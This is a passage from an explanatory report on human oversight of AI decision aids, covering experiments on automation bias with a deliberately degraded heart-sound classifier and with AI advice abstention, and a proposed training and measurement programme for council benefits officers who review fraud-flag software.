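Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether answering before seeing the AI's answer helps when an AI system gets worse. Between October 2023 and May 2024, they asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing the sound, and half recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's.

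The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then set it to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Every recommendation in the last ten was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy on those sounds is the same as the catch rate. It was 65% among participants who saw the advice first and 52% among those who answered first, barely better than guessing. The difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it doesn't establish that answering first did harm, but it makes a large benefit on those ten sounds very unlikely.

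The first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so participants could still judge the sounds on their own. But their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led people to question themselves instead of the system. The nudge trial used an accuracy figure to make doctors more careful, but the outdated figure here may have made participants less careful.

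Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

The four blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. Few real systems collapse this quickly. The task may also explain why answering first helped with meals but not with heart sounds. Someone who looks carefully at a plate can see the rice that the AI missed, but it is easier to doubt that one heard a faint murmur, especially for the 46% of participants with no professional experience. If so, answering first should help the officer more when she adds up payslips than when she judges whether a tenant's explanation is believable.

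### Software that withholds advice

Software can also withhold a recommendation that is likely to be wrong, so that the reviewer cannot defer to it. Similarly, the EDPS recommends that welfare systems alert a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, and hand over the case if necessary.

When an AI withholds some advice, people treat the rest of its advice differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the decisions in the middle. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

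Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% switched if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38% if it had always given it. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own opinion, and are more open to advice when they have to weigh it less often.

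More switching is not necessarily an improvement for a reviewer. The advice in this experiment was always sound, so there were no errors to catch. The researchers withheld it at random but told participants that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial. This may have made the remaining advice look better than it was, as visible agreement did in the used-car experiment. If software offers advice only selectively, an experienced officer might accept more of the recommendations it does make, including the wrong ones.

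Withholding recommendations also takes time. If the software gives no recommendation on ten of the officer's 60 files, and she needs 12 minutes to decide each one from scratch, those ten take 120 of her 420 minutes. Her decisions on them will improve only if she is right more often without the recommendation than with it.

### A programme for one team

Suppose the council has ten benefits officers and wants to prepare them to review the software's recommendations. Published guidance agrees on much of what they need. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The London guidance from LOTI and Shoosmiths sets a similar standard. Such guidance rests mostly on expert judgement, so the table lists it separately from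 evidence.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data exercises using the team's own cases | Tested for knowledge, plausible for decisions | Doctors learned to read test results |
| Practice on planted errors | Tested in small laboratory studies, recommended | People checked more after seeing failures |
| Protected minutes per file | Tested indirectly, recommended | Time pressure raised overreliance in some experiments |
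| Authority to refuse without penalty | Recommended | EDPS and Duke Health |
| Some unaided work | Plausible | Conflicting evidence on skill loss |
| Separate staff who check outcomes by group | Recommended | EDPS, and the sample sizes needed to see a gap |

The evidence concerns each step separately, so the combination is only plausible.

**Data exercises.** Officers could count how many of last year's fraud flags were right, work out how often a flagged claimant was honest, and list the people whom the records leave out. The EDPS adds that reviewers need to know how to override the system, what their review is for, and how to judge cases where the rules leave room for discretion. It also suggests telling them whether to watch more closely for one kind of error. Before writing the course, the council must therefore decide whether it is more worried about wrongful refusals or wrongful payments.

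**Planted errors.** *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether staff can recognise mistakes in AI advice. Airport security already does something similar with Threat Image Projection software, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The council could put invented claims into the ordinary queue, as long as somebody removes them before a payment or letter goes out.

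The failure-exposure studies suggest that most of the invented claims should carry correct recommendations and that the errors should be of several kinds. The errors should come after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct AI suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of them wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

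**Protected time.** Training takes time away from reviewing files. Suppose that each week an officer spends an hour on exercises, reviews 10 invented files at 7 minutes each, and decides 15 of her 300 real files from scratch at 12 minutes each. If her workload stays the same, she has 6.3 minutes for each remaining file instead of 7. In the time-budget model, training raises her catch rate from 45% to 53% if she keeps the full 7 minutes, but only to 46% if she has 6.3. To keep reviews at 7 minutes, the council would need about one extra officer for every ten.

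The EDPS also suggests having a second person review important decisions. How well this works depends on how much time each person has. In the model, two officers working independently for 7 minutes each would catch about 70% of errors between them, while one officer with 12 minutes would catch 80%. A second reviewer who can see the first decision may add even less, since she may simply agree with it.

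**Authority.** From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. The council could drop any rule that a manager must sign an override. It could also ask for written reasons on a random sample of all decisions, so that disagreeing with the software creates no more paperwork than agreeing with it, though this second idea is only plausible.

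**Unaided work.** The 15 files that each officer decides from scratch should be chosen at random, with the software's recommendation hidden. Schlicker and colleagues think that making people form their own judgement may help preserve their skills, though their experiment did not test this. Hiding the recommendations also lets the council compare decisions made with and without the software.

**Outcome checks.** A failing system is much easier to detect by checking outcomes than by reviewing cases in the queue. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI got 4 of the second ten sounds wrong, and most participants never noticed a problem. If the AI had been 96% accurate, the chance of at least 4 errors in ten would have been about 1 in 2,300, so anyone comparing its answers with confirmed diagnoses would have known at once that something was wrong.

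The council's analysts can do this for each group of claimants by rechecking a sample of decisions. The EDPS advises drawing a sample that represents different groups, and checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that sampling finds errors only after the decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no correction. The analysts therefore need the power to suspend the recommendations and reopen similar cases. They can use appeals and complaints to decide where to look for errors.

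### Measuring whether it works

A team that reports only its catch rate can reach 100% by rejecting every recommendation. The table shows how different review habits perform on 1,000 files when the software is wrong on 100 of them.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Selective | 30% | 1.5% | 84 |
| Suspicious | 50% | 10% | 140 |
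| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 900 |

A drill with only planted errors would rank these reviewers in almost exactly the wrong order. The council also needs files whose recommendations it knows are right, and it can take these files from the analysts' rechecked sample.

Suppose an officer catches 12 of 40 planted errors. Her catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. A colleague who catches 18 of 40 scores 15 points higher, but the margin of error on that difference is about 21 points. Even if all ten officers had the same true catch rate of 30%, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 22 points by chance. Ranking officers by these scores would reward and punish them largely at random, and would give them a reason to hunt for planted files instead of real errors.

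The results are much more useful for the whole team. If the ten officers together catch 120 of 400 planted errors, their catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 35%. If they wrongly change 6 of 400 correct recommendations, their wrongful override rate is 1.5%, with an interval of 0.7% to 3.2%. When the software errs on one file in ten, a team that catches 30% of errors introduces more errors than it corrects if it changes more than 3.3% of correct recommendations, so this team is probably helping.

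To see whether the programme raises the catch rate from 30% to 45%, the council needs about 160 planted errors before the programme starts and 160 afterwards, or 16 per officer each time. Officers could start the training in a random order, a few each month, so that the council does not mistake the effect of a software update or a quiet season for an effect of the training.

Planted files can also show whether officers catch errors equally well for all groups of claimants, without waiting months for appeals. The council can prepare two copies of a file with the same fault but different claimant details, and give each to a different officer. About 160 errors per group would be enough to detect a difference between catch rates of 30% and 45%. This test measures only how officers respond to errors, so the analysts still have to check whether the software makes more errors for one group.

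Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible ways to judge success, which are whether people working with the AI do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people working alone. Their participants did worse than the AI on the first ten sounds, and worse than their own unaided answers on the other thirty. According to Mishra and colleagues, a review of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

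The council can run both comparisons, using the rechecked sample for the software's error rate and the 15 weekly files for the officers' unaided decisions. If the team does worse than the software, the council should look first at wrongful overrides. If the team does worse than officers deciding alone, more training is unlikely to be the quickest remedy. The council could start by hiding the software's recommendation on the kinds of file where it worsens decisions most.
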